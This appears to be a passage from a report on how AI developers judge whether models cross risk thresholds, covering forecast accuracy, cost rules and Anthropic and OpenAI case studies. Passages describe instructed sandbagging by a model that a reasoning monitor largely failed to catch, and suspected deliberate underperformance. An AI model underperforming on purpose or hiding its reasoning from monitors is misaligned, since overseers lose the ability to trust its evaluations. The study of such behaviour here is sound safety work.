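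A more basic problem is that a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are sparse. Some workshop participants doubted that the extra detail was worth it. A model with ten factors also has 45 pairs of factors that might be correlated, and most current models assume that none are. This is rarely realistic, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

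Test scores are also a weak basis for estimating risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, they are better evidence that an ability exists than of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Scores can also saturate. SaferAI's mapping stops at the hardest task, so any two models that solve it get the same estimated risk.

The most serious objection to using this kind of risk model for threshold judgments is that it leaves out scenarios. Nine scenarios cover only part of what attackers might do, so their total is closer to a lower bound on the risk. That can help show that an AI system is dangerous, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that the system hasn't crossed the threshold. A low total therefore doesn't justify withholding safeguards.

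Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts find where they disagree. The ransomware study supports this. The human and simulated panels gave largely similar estimates of the chances of success, and most of the difference between their totals came from the number of attackers and attempts. A developer that learned this would know to study how criminals adopt new tools, and would gain little from another hacking test. Jackson and colleagues similarly favor keeping several models with different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of the total loss, the developer can still act on the results if the same safeguard reduces the loss most in every model.

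This is a good argument for building such models, but it doesn't make their totals accurate. Nobody has checked them against real losses, and attackers and AI systems are changing so fast that such a check would be hard to interpret. SaferAI hopes to use its models to predict the results of uplift trials before they run, which would at least test some of the factors. An easier check is to ask the same experts to estimate the annual loss directly, before they see the model's total. If their answer is $50 million and their factors multiply to $324 million, they should find out why before a developer relies on either number.

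## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Some forecasts of AI progress already have known outcomes, unlike SaferAI's loss estimates. A developer that asks experts when an ability will arrive should know how often experts' past forecasts have been wrong, and whether they were too early or too late.

### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, the standard measure is the *Brier score*, the average of

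(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

In a survey about the year 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI, asked people to forecast what were in effect threshold judgments. The question was whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in several areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers. OpenAI raised the level in all three of these areas:

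| Area | Median probability | (*p* − *o*)² |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone. If OpenAI had not changed the third level, the average would have been 0.12.

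Predictions without probabilities are harder to grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether that is a good hit rate depends on how likely the predicted events were, which is hard to judge without stated probabilities.

Most AI forecasts can't be scored soon, because they concern dates decades away or very rare events. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. After a year without an epidemic, their Brier scores are 0.00001 and 0.0002, a negligible difference. Even if the higher estimate is right, the chance of seeing no epidemic for 46 years is about 50%. Forecasts can also become impossible to score when companies change their definitions. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025, so the survey's question about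 that risk level was never resolved.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Over four months they answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and they had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

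By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
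| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The experts did better on all four questions, but they still thought the gold medal was very unlikely.

The four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be, because they largely share a cause. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and a forecaster who missed that would get all four questions wrong. The same participants overestimated progress in carbon capture. The median forecasts for how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024 were 0.32 million tons for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts, but the actual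 figure was 0.01 million. Assuming faster progress in every technology would therefore have made the carbon capture forecasts worse.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited the simple rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

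Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The organizers had also hoped to use this accuracy to judge whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the results gave them no way to do so.

### An ability that had already arrived

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, is closer to the judgments developers have to make. It summarizes the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 practiced forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

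Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team on the test until after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants had predicted.

The same experts thought precautions would remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

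The experts' forecasts, taken literally, imply that the o3 result should have raised their estimate to 1.5%, but a later survey casts doubt on whether people update that way. Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a nearly identical question for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median answer was still 0.3%. These were different people, and they may have thought the test mattered less than the earlier panel did. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that experts who say the risk would be five times higher if a model passed will still think so once it passes.

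### Later forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of test scores were much more accurate in the AI Digest survey. Its 421 participants came mainly through the site's newsletter and its account on X. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
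|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive because OpenAI announced o3's 24% score while the survey was still open, so some participants had already seen much of the increase. The Cybench error matters more for risk thresholds. Epoch AI suggests that many participants didn't extend the trend and that they expected companies not to publish high hacking scores. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

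The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel of AI experts and superforecasters did worse at predicting METR's time horizon. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked the panel how long a task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

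The panel's forecast is almost exactly what the old trend of doubling every 7 months would give. At that rate, 1.5 hours on April 20 would grow to 3.4 hours by the end of December, 8.4 months later. With the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January, it would grow to 5.8 hours. Bad timing also contributed to the error, since Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview, which had the ability being forecast, when the survey opened.

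The experts' longer-range forecast is harder to defend. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, but even if the horizon doubled only every 7 months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 8 by the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028. The experts may have expected a slowdown, but none had appeared.

People who follow these measurements professionally have also guessed both too high and too low. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra raised her forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100, but METR's November figure roughly matched her original forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an expectation that was too low. It now estimates that the time horizon on large, easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, rather than the expected 4 or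 so, which shows that a forecast can be right about an average and still be far off for the kind of work a threshold concerns.

### Forecasts of real-world effects

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 participants to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI models. These predictions erred in the opposite direction.

| | Three core tasks completed with models | With internet only |
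|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| All participants' median forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The median forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 novices with AI models would succeed, and four did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues caution against concluding much from one noisy comparison.

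Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test and overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Participants in the AI Digest survey underestimated OpenAI's biological risk level. That is compatible with forecasters overestimating the help to novices, because a company can raise its risk level as a precaution when it can't rule out a danger.

Revenue forecasts were too low. The median participant in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. With the same growth rate and the correct starting figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The outdated figure thus accounts for about half of the error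 in proportional terms, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest. The same participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

*AI 2027*, the scenario whose growth curve provoked the dispute over extrapolation, shows a similar split. It overestimated the best SWE-Bench Verified score for mid-2025 (85% predicted, 74.5% actual) and underestimated the leading company's annualized revenue ($18 billion predicted, about $20 billion actual, for OpenAI). *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, based on an average across categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, partly because seven of them concern computing power. By August, *Q2.5 2026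 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. The group grades its own work, but it publishes the predictions, so others can check the calculations.

The largest recent surprise was how much AI sped up research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration until it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the speed-up was also much larger than he had expected.

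In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, based on METR's estimate and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

How wrong these forecasters were depends on where the true value is in METR's range of about 1.3 to 3. If it is at the bottom, Greenblatt's forecast was fine. Outsiders can't narrow the range much without the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. People at Anthropic can see that evidence, so they could have made a better forecast without having more forecasting skill.

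### Current forecasts side by side

Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board now differ by more than 20 years, but they answer different questions.

| Source and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that a commercially available AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost? (Assuming this happens before 2100) | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 |
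| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | When would a company rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI? (Assuming no deliberate slowdown) | Probably during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Will AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrive before 2028? (Same assumption) | 35–65% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | When will "powerful AI" arrive, meaning roughly AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields? | By early 2027 |

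Anthropic's prediction is a company position, not a survey of its staff, and the company gave no probability for it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but argues that it should define the prediction more precisely and add intermediate ones. The post also describes the prediction as unlikely to come true on time.

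The panel's forecast is also later than its median year of 2050 suggests, because that year assumes such an AI will arrive before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20%, the year by which the AI is as likely as not to have arrived is closer to 2057.

The panel and the AI Futures Project forecast different levels of ability, but this explains little of the gap between them. The project gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The panel's experts gave only about a 20% chance that AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals by 2039, even though that is easier. The wording of the questions may explain more. When surveys have asked AI researchers differently worded questions that should have nearly the same answer, the resulting dates have been decades apart. The panel's question uses the "every occupation"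 form, which tends to produce later dates. It also asks when most panelists will agree that the AI exists, which could be some time after it does.

The project's revisions suggest how much the date and the new evidence matter. In August, its three forecasters gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for an AI that a company would keep even if it meant firing all its human software engineers. In November, mainly because of METR's report, all three expected the harder milestone of automated researchers during 2027. Their forecasts had become earlier by between one year and more than two. If the panel's experts shifted their median by as much, it would still be in the late 2040s.

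The rest of the gap, well over half of it, comes from differences in wording and from real disagreement about how quickly automated AI research would lead to AI that can do everyone else's job. Separating the two would require asking both groups the same question. The groups also differ in who belongs to them. The panel recruits AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, while the project's forecasters became known for a scenario with very early dates.

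The AI Futures Project's November forecast deserves attention because the project publishes its methods and grades its past work. But its extrapolations, which mostly point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, rely on much of the same data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The project's forecasts also change a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and by August it was November 2027. In August, Eli Lifland's 80% range for the same milestone ran from June 2027 to October 2070. For a company planning its safeguards, a range that wide is probably more useful than a median.

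### How much weight each source deserves

Where there is a measured series, a panel should start from the trend line and explain any departure from it, because neither superforecasters nor experts beat the trend line in the tournament. The panel's time-horizon forecast shows that the choice of trend matters, so the organizer should show panelists both the recent and long-run rates.

Specialists did better at predicting AI test scores, superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial, and the two groups were equally accurate over the whole tournament. There is therefore no good case for always preferring one group, and a developer can recruit both and take the median of their forecasts for questions like these. The developer can also test forecasters on short-term predictions, but the tournament results give no reason to expect those who do best to be right about catastrophe.

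Forecasts of AI's effects outside tests have been too high in some cases and too low in others, so a developer can't correct an expert estimate by raising or lowering it. The developer needs to use wider intervals and, where possible, run a trial.

Testing a model is a better way to find out whether it has an ability now than any forecast. Experts who answered "after 2030" for the virology test had an outdated picture of AI. A developer using the panel's time-horizon forecast to plan for a three-hour threshold would have expected to have about seven months, but METR's measurement came 18 days after the survey opened.

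## Reaching a verdict when the evidence does not settle it

Even a direct test can leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the score may fall close to the threshold or the test may measure something slightly different. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model with stronger safeguards, and it can choose sensibly if it has rough estimates of how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold and how bad each possible mistake would be.

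### Acting on a small probability

Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *L* the expected loss they would avert if it has. Installing the safeguards costs *C* either way. Leaving them out costs *pL* on average. The developer should therefore install them when

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose misuse filters cost $30 million a year and also block legitimate work worth $20 million, so *C* is $50 million. If the model has crossed the threshold, attackers would use it to cause an expected $2.5 billion of damage. The filters would prevent 80% of that, so *L* is $2 billion. The cutoff is 50/2,000, or 2.5%. At a probability of 10%, the filters would prevent an expected $200 million of damage at a cost of $50 million. A developer that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would be using a cutoff of 50%, which is 20 times too high.

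*L* is the hardest part to estimate. If the $2 billion could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the cutoff could be from 0.25% to 25%. *L* also depends on the alternatives available to attackers. If they could switch to an unprotected model that is nearly as good, the filters might avert only $500 million, and the cutoff would rise to 10%. Raising the cutoff for this reason is correct for one company, but if every company does it, none adds safeguards.

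Further testing can make precautions cheaper. If there is a 10% chance that the filters are needed, a conclusive test would be worth up to $45 million, because the developer would then pay for the filters only if it needed them, which would cut their average cost from $50 million to $5 million. The developer should still run the filters while it waits for the result.

Over-caution does harm, and *C* should include that harm. In cybersecurity, over-caution can add to the danger, because people who repair software need the same abilities as people who attack it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive work. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. Treating users differently is one way to lower *C*. Anthropic similarly released one underlying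 model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards.

### How early to act

The cost rule assumes that a developer can switch safeguards on at once. Suppose instead that a model is just below the threshold at one test and a slightly better version crosses it the next day. The developer finds out at the following test, and then needs time to install protection. If it tests every *I* months, needs *S* months for installation, and ability doubles every *D* months, ability can grow in the meantime by a factor of

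2^((*I* + *S*)/*D*)

If tests are six months apart, safeguards take four months to install, and the doubling time is METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, the factor is 2^2.78, or about 7. The table shows the effect of other schedules. Its last column uses the 3.6-month doubling time to give the measured time horizon at which a developer would have to start installing safeguards to have them ready at 40 hours.

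| Months between tests | Months to install | Growth, 7-month doubling | Growth, 3.6-month doubling | Start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 5.8 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 hours |
| 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 0 (built in advance) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 13 hours |
| 1 | 0 (built in advance) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 33 hours |

These figures include no margin for test error or sudden jumps. If the upper end of a test's interval is twice its central estimate, the developer should halve the starting point. A jump equal to four extra months of progress, like the one estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, raises the factor in the first row from 7 to about 15.

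Public models had already reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November, so a company with a 40-hour threshold would have passed every starting point in the table except the last. At the present pace, setting a wide margin mostly means acting now. Shortening the delays is more useful, and a month saved on installation helps as much as a month saved between tests. OpenAI got a head start of this kind in biology. It set out its plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, the month before it first applied them to a product, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

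Nobody has measured a doubling time for the ability to help make a pathogen, so the sevenfold figure doesn't carry over to biology. There, a developer could ask experts whether ten more months of ordinary progress might take the model over the threshold, and start work if they say yes. Google DeepMind's framework includes a similar margin. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold), and a model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the level itself within months. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but not the critical capability level.

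A developer can also test during training instead of on a calendar schedule. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 this way and gave its decision-makers the best score any snapshot achieved.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for weapons-related help to people with basic technical training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company designed most of its tests to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, because confirming that it had would take much harder tasks and usually a trial with people.

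Anthropic ran one such trial, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average (±13 points). Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11), and those with Opus 4 scored 63% (±13). Both models ran without safeguards. Anthropic put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

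Anthropic had concluded that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was below both figures, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That was the right reading, given how small the groups were. If the ± figures are 95% margins, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.4 times, a range that includes 2.8.

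The other evidence was mixed. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. But Opus 4 scored 83% on one of two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats a score above 80% as a sign that a model has crossed the threshold. Several outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and described the stronger safeguards as "a precautionary, provisional action".

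Anthropic released Sonnet 4 at the same time with the ordinary safeguards, but the virology tasks support that verdict less well. The model scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic rules out a crossing only below 50%, and its own rule calls for more evaluation when scores fall between 50% and 80%. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the 80% line, but this shows only that the tasks didn't establish a crossing. The verdict therefore had to rest on the uplift trial and Deloitte's testers, and the trial used an earlier, probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

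### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI first applied that level on July 17, 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High capability" although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice this much. Treating a system as High commits OpenAI to the safeguards even if it hasn't concluded that the system has reached that level. This is a sensible way to word a verdict when the probability cutoff for acting is well below 50%.

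OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol later got the same rating. According to OpenAI, that model could find flaws in software and build parts of an attack, but it fell short of Critical because it couldn't carry out a whole attack on its own.

OpenAI's framework defines a Critical model as one that can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On August 6, after a few days of test results and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. It announced this the next day. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use in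 which the model acted on its own.

By September 1 OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

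A successful attack through an unknown flaw is much stronger evidence than any test score, because it demonstrates the ability itself. The definition requires "many" systems, and the published examples cover only a few, so OpenAI had to generalize. Waiting for more examples would have been unwise, given the damage such attacks can do.

Six months passed between the first High rating and a possible Critical one. A company that tested twice a year could have rated a model High in one round of testing and had to consider a Critical rating in the next.

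### Astra's biology ratings

OpenAI also had to place Astra on the biology scale without a demonstration that settled its level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with human experts on four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. For three tests, OpenAI set the comparison score at that of an expert who beats about 80% of the others. For the tacit knowledge test, it used the score of the experts' most common answers.

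| Test | Line | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. The resulting score is an upper limit on the model's ability, which a developer needs in order to rule out a dangerous capability. Counting refusals this way also raises the number of tests above the line from two to three. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory trials might eventually change this. It is considering retiring the two tests in the lower rows because they may be saturated.

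OpenAI used four other tests, three of them new, for the Critical level, which concerns helping experts with new and highly dangerous threats. In one of the four, the model has to predict how single changes to a human protein affect its function. After internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI set the cutoff at 0.60, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40 at best and also fell short on the other three tests, so OpenAI ruled out Critical.

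Here the experts estimated which score would matter, and the test showed whether the model scored above or below it. Combining the two kinds of evidence this way lets the company set the cutoff before it sees the model's score. But the verdict is only as good as the experts' guess about what a protein-prediction score means for weapons. OpenAI calls the cutoffs preliminary and says they are difficult to set.

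The verdict also assumes that Astra did its best on the biology tests. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it held back on the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to underperform, which weakens every verdict based on low scores.

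OpenAI kept the same biology and cyber ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) supports the biology rating, finding mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but could not confidently rule it out, partly because the model might have deliberately underperformed.

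### From failed tests to expert argument

Anthropic's judgments on its higher biological threshold, which concerns helping well-resourced groups develop new weapons, show how the burden of proof has moved. In May 2025 Anthropic could rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it, largely because the model couldn't consistently complete computational biology tasks even with specialized tools.

By April 2026, few failures remained as evidence that a model had not crossed a threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model nearly matched leading specialists at predicting what a biological sequence does. Anthropic considered the lower threshold, for known weapons, probably crossed. It still judged the higher one not crossed, but now based this on what experts thought the model lacked. More than a dozen experts tried the model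 and rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time but didn't consistently produce new insights. They also found it poor at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

Anthropic also had trial results. People who used Mythos Preview to write a virology protocol made 4.3 critical errors on average, and none produced a complete protocol. With its predecessors, the average was 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had the worse result despite being generally more capable than Opus 4.5, so a difference of one error is probably noise, and the improvement to 4.3 is hard to interpret.

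Expert argument is harder to check than a failed test, which anyone with access to the model can rerun. If specialists say that a model lacks scientific judgment, a reader needs to know who they were, how long they used it, and whether better prompting might have supplied what was missing. The argument can also weaken gradually, with no clear point at which it stops holding. For Mythos 5, Anthropic again judged that the model was below the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By then Anthropic had changed the threshold from significant help to standing in for scarce experts, so the verdict depended heavily on the threshold's wording.

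Events outside the tests can also change an assessment. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models during cybersecurity tests.

In November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models got different cyber verdicts. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest level, while FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 in its lower tier because the model could not mount new kinds of attack on its own. A customer or regulator can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the models differ, the thresholds differ, or both, and would need both models' results on the same tests to compare them. FutureSearch gives a 78% chance that Anthropic will declare a model over one of its next thresholds, or activate the matching safeguards,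 by May 21, 2027. It expects this to come mainly from the AI research threshold rather than from biology or cyber.

### When the published evidence is too weak for the verdict

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that the model was very likely below the relevant thresholds, but said he would have been much less sure if he had known only what the system card contained. The same criticism applies to many system cards.

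In biology, the verdict seemed to depend mostly on a written uplift trial whose result was extremely close to the threshold. In cybersecurity, the model had saturated most of the tests, and Anthropic gave neither a threshold nor an argument for its conclusion. On AI research, Anthropic's rule would have let it conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold even if a quarter of the staff it asked believed the model could do a junior researcher's job. Greenblatt still thought Anthropic was probably evaluating its models better than other companies were.

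His own confidence came from elsewhere, including METR's measurements and above all *continuity*, the assumption that a new model is a modest step beyond the last one. This argument is legitimate and can have a large effect. Suppose a trial result is three times as likely from a model that has crossed as from one that hasn't. An assessor who starts from a 2% chance of a crossing, because the previous model's record suggests it, ends up at 6%, while one who sees no reason to expect continuity and starts from 30% ends up at 56%. If the cutoff for adding safeguards were 10%, they would reach opposite decisions, but with the 2.5% cutoff in the earlier example, both would add them.

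Continuity is a weaker argument if the developer built the new model differently. Greenblatt assumed that Opus 4.5 was not a big increase in scale. A reader replied that Anthropic might have used far more reinforcement learning than for earlier Opus models, because the company now had suitable hardware. Outsiders can't settle this, but Anthropic can, and it could publish how much more computing power it used in each stage of training.

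A steady trend in general capability scores gives little assurance that a new model is below a risk threshold if the previous model was already close to it. GPT-5.6 Sol could produce pieces of an attack, and its successor put them together. An ordinary gain in ability may be enough for that last step.

Greenblatt asked for tasks that take a person a week or two, stated thresholds for cyber, and outside judgments on biology. He would also have accepted a frank statement that good evaluation is too difficult, that the verdict is a best guess, and that it gives outsiders little assurance. Such a statement would take a company almost no effort, and readers would at least know how much to rely on the verdict.

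### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report. A second team, Alignment Stress Testing, writes a critique of the report. Both documents go to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, oversee the process. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide.

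In both cases the people who decide work for the company that pays for the safeguards, and that company may bear only part of the losses the safeguards prevent. In the earlier example, the filters cost $50 million and avert $2 billion in losses, so the cost rule gives the public a cutoff of 2.5%. If the company would bear only $200 million of those losses, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own cutoff is 50/200, or 25%. At a probability of 10%, a company that followed its own interest would leave the filters off, even if it assessed the evidence honestly.

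A company can also benefit from reporting that its model has crossed a threshold, because announcing the first model with critical hacking abilities advertises the model's capability even as it admits the danger. On balance, though, delays and blocked customers cost the company more than the publicity is worth, so outsiders should usually be more suspicious of a verdict of "not crossed".

Internal criticism helps only if it isn't suppressed. The person who writes the review shouldn't report to anyone responsible for the release date. If the chief executive overrules the reviewers, the published verdict should include their objection, with any dangerous detail removed, so that readers can tell a unanimous judgment from a narrow one.

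Writing down the reasons for a verdict also constrains the next one. If a company has stated which result would change its mind, it can't easily explain that result away later. It can still revise that criterion, but it has to do so openly.

### A form for recording a verdict

The form below fits on a page. The entries on the right are invented and use the numbers from the examples above.

| Entry | Example |
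|---|---|
| Model, version and test conditions | Model X, snapshot of March 3, safeguards removed, full tools |
| Threshold, in the exact words of the policy | "Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds…", version 2 |
| Verdict: crossed, not crossed, or not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Probability of a crossing, with each assessor's first answer | 6% (1%, 4%, 13%) |
| Cutoff, and the date on which it was set | 2.5% ($50 million / $2 billion), set January 10 |
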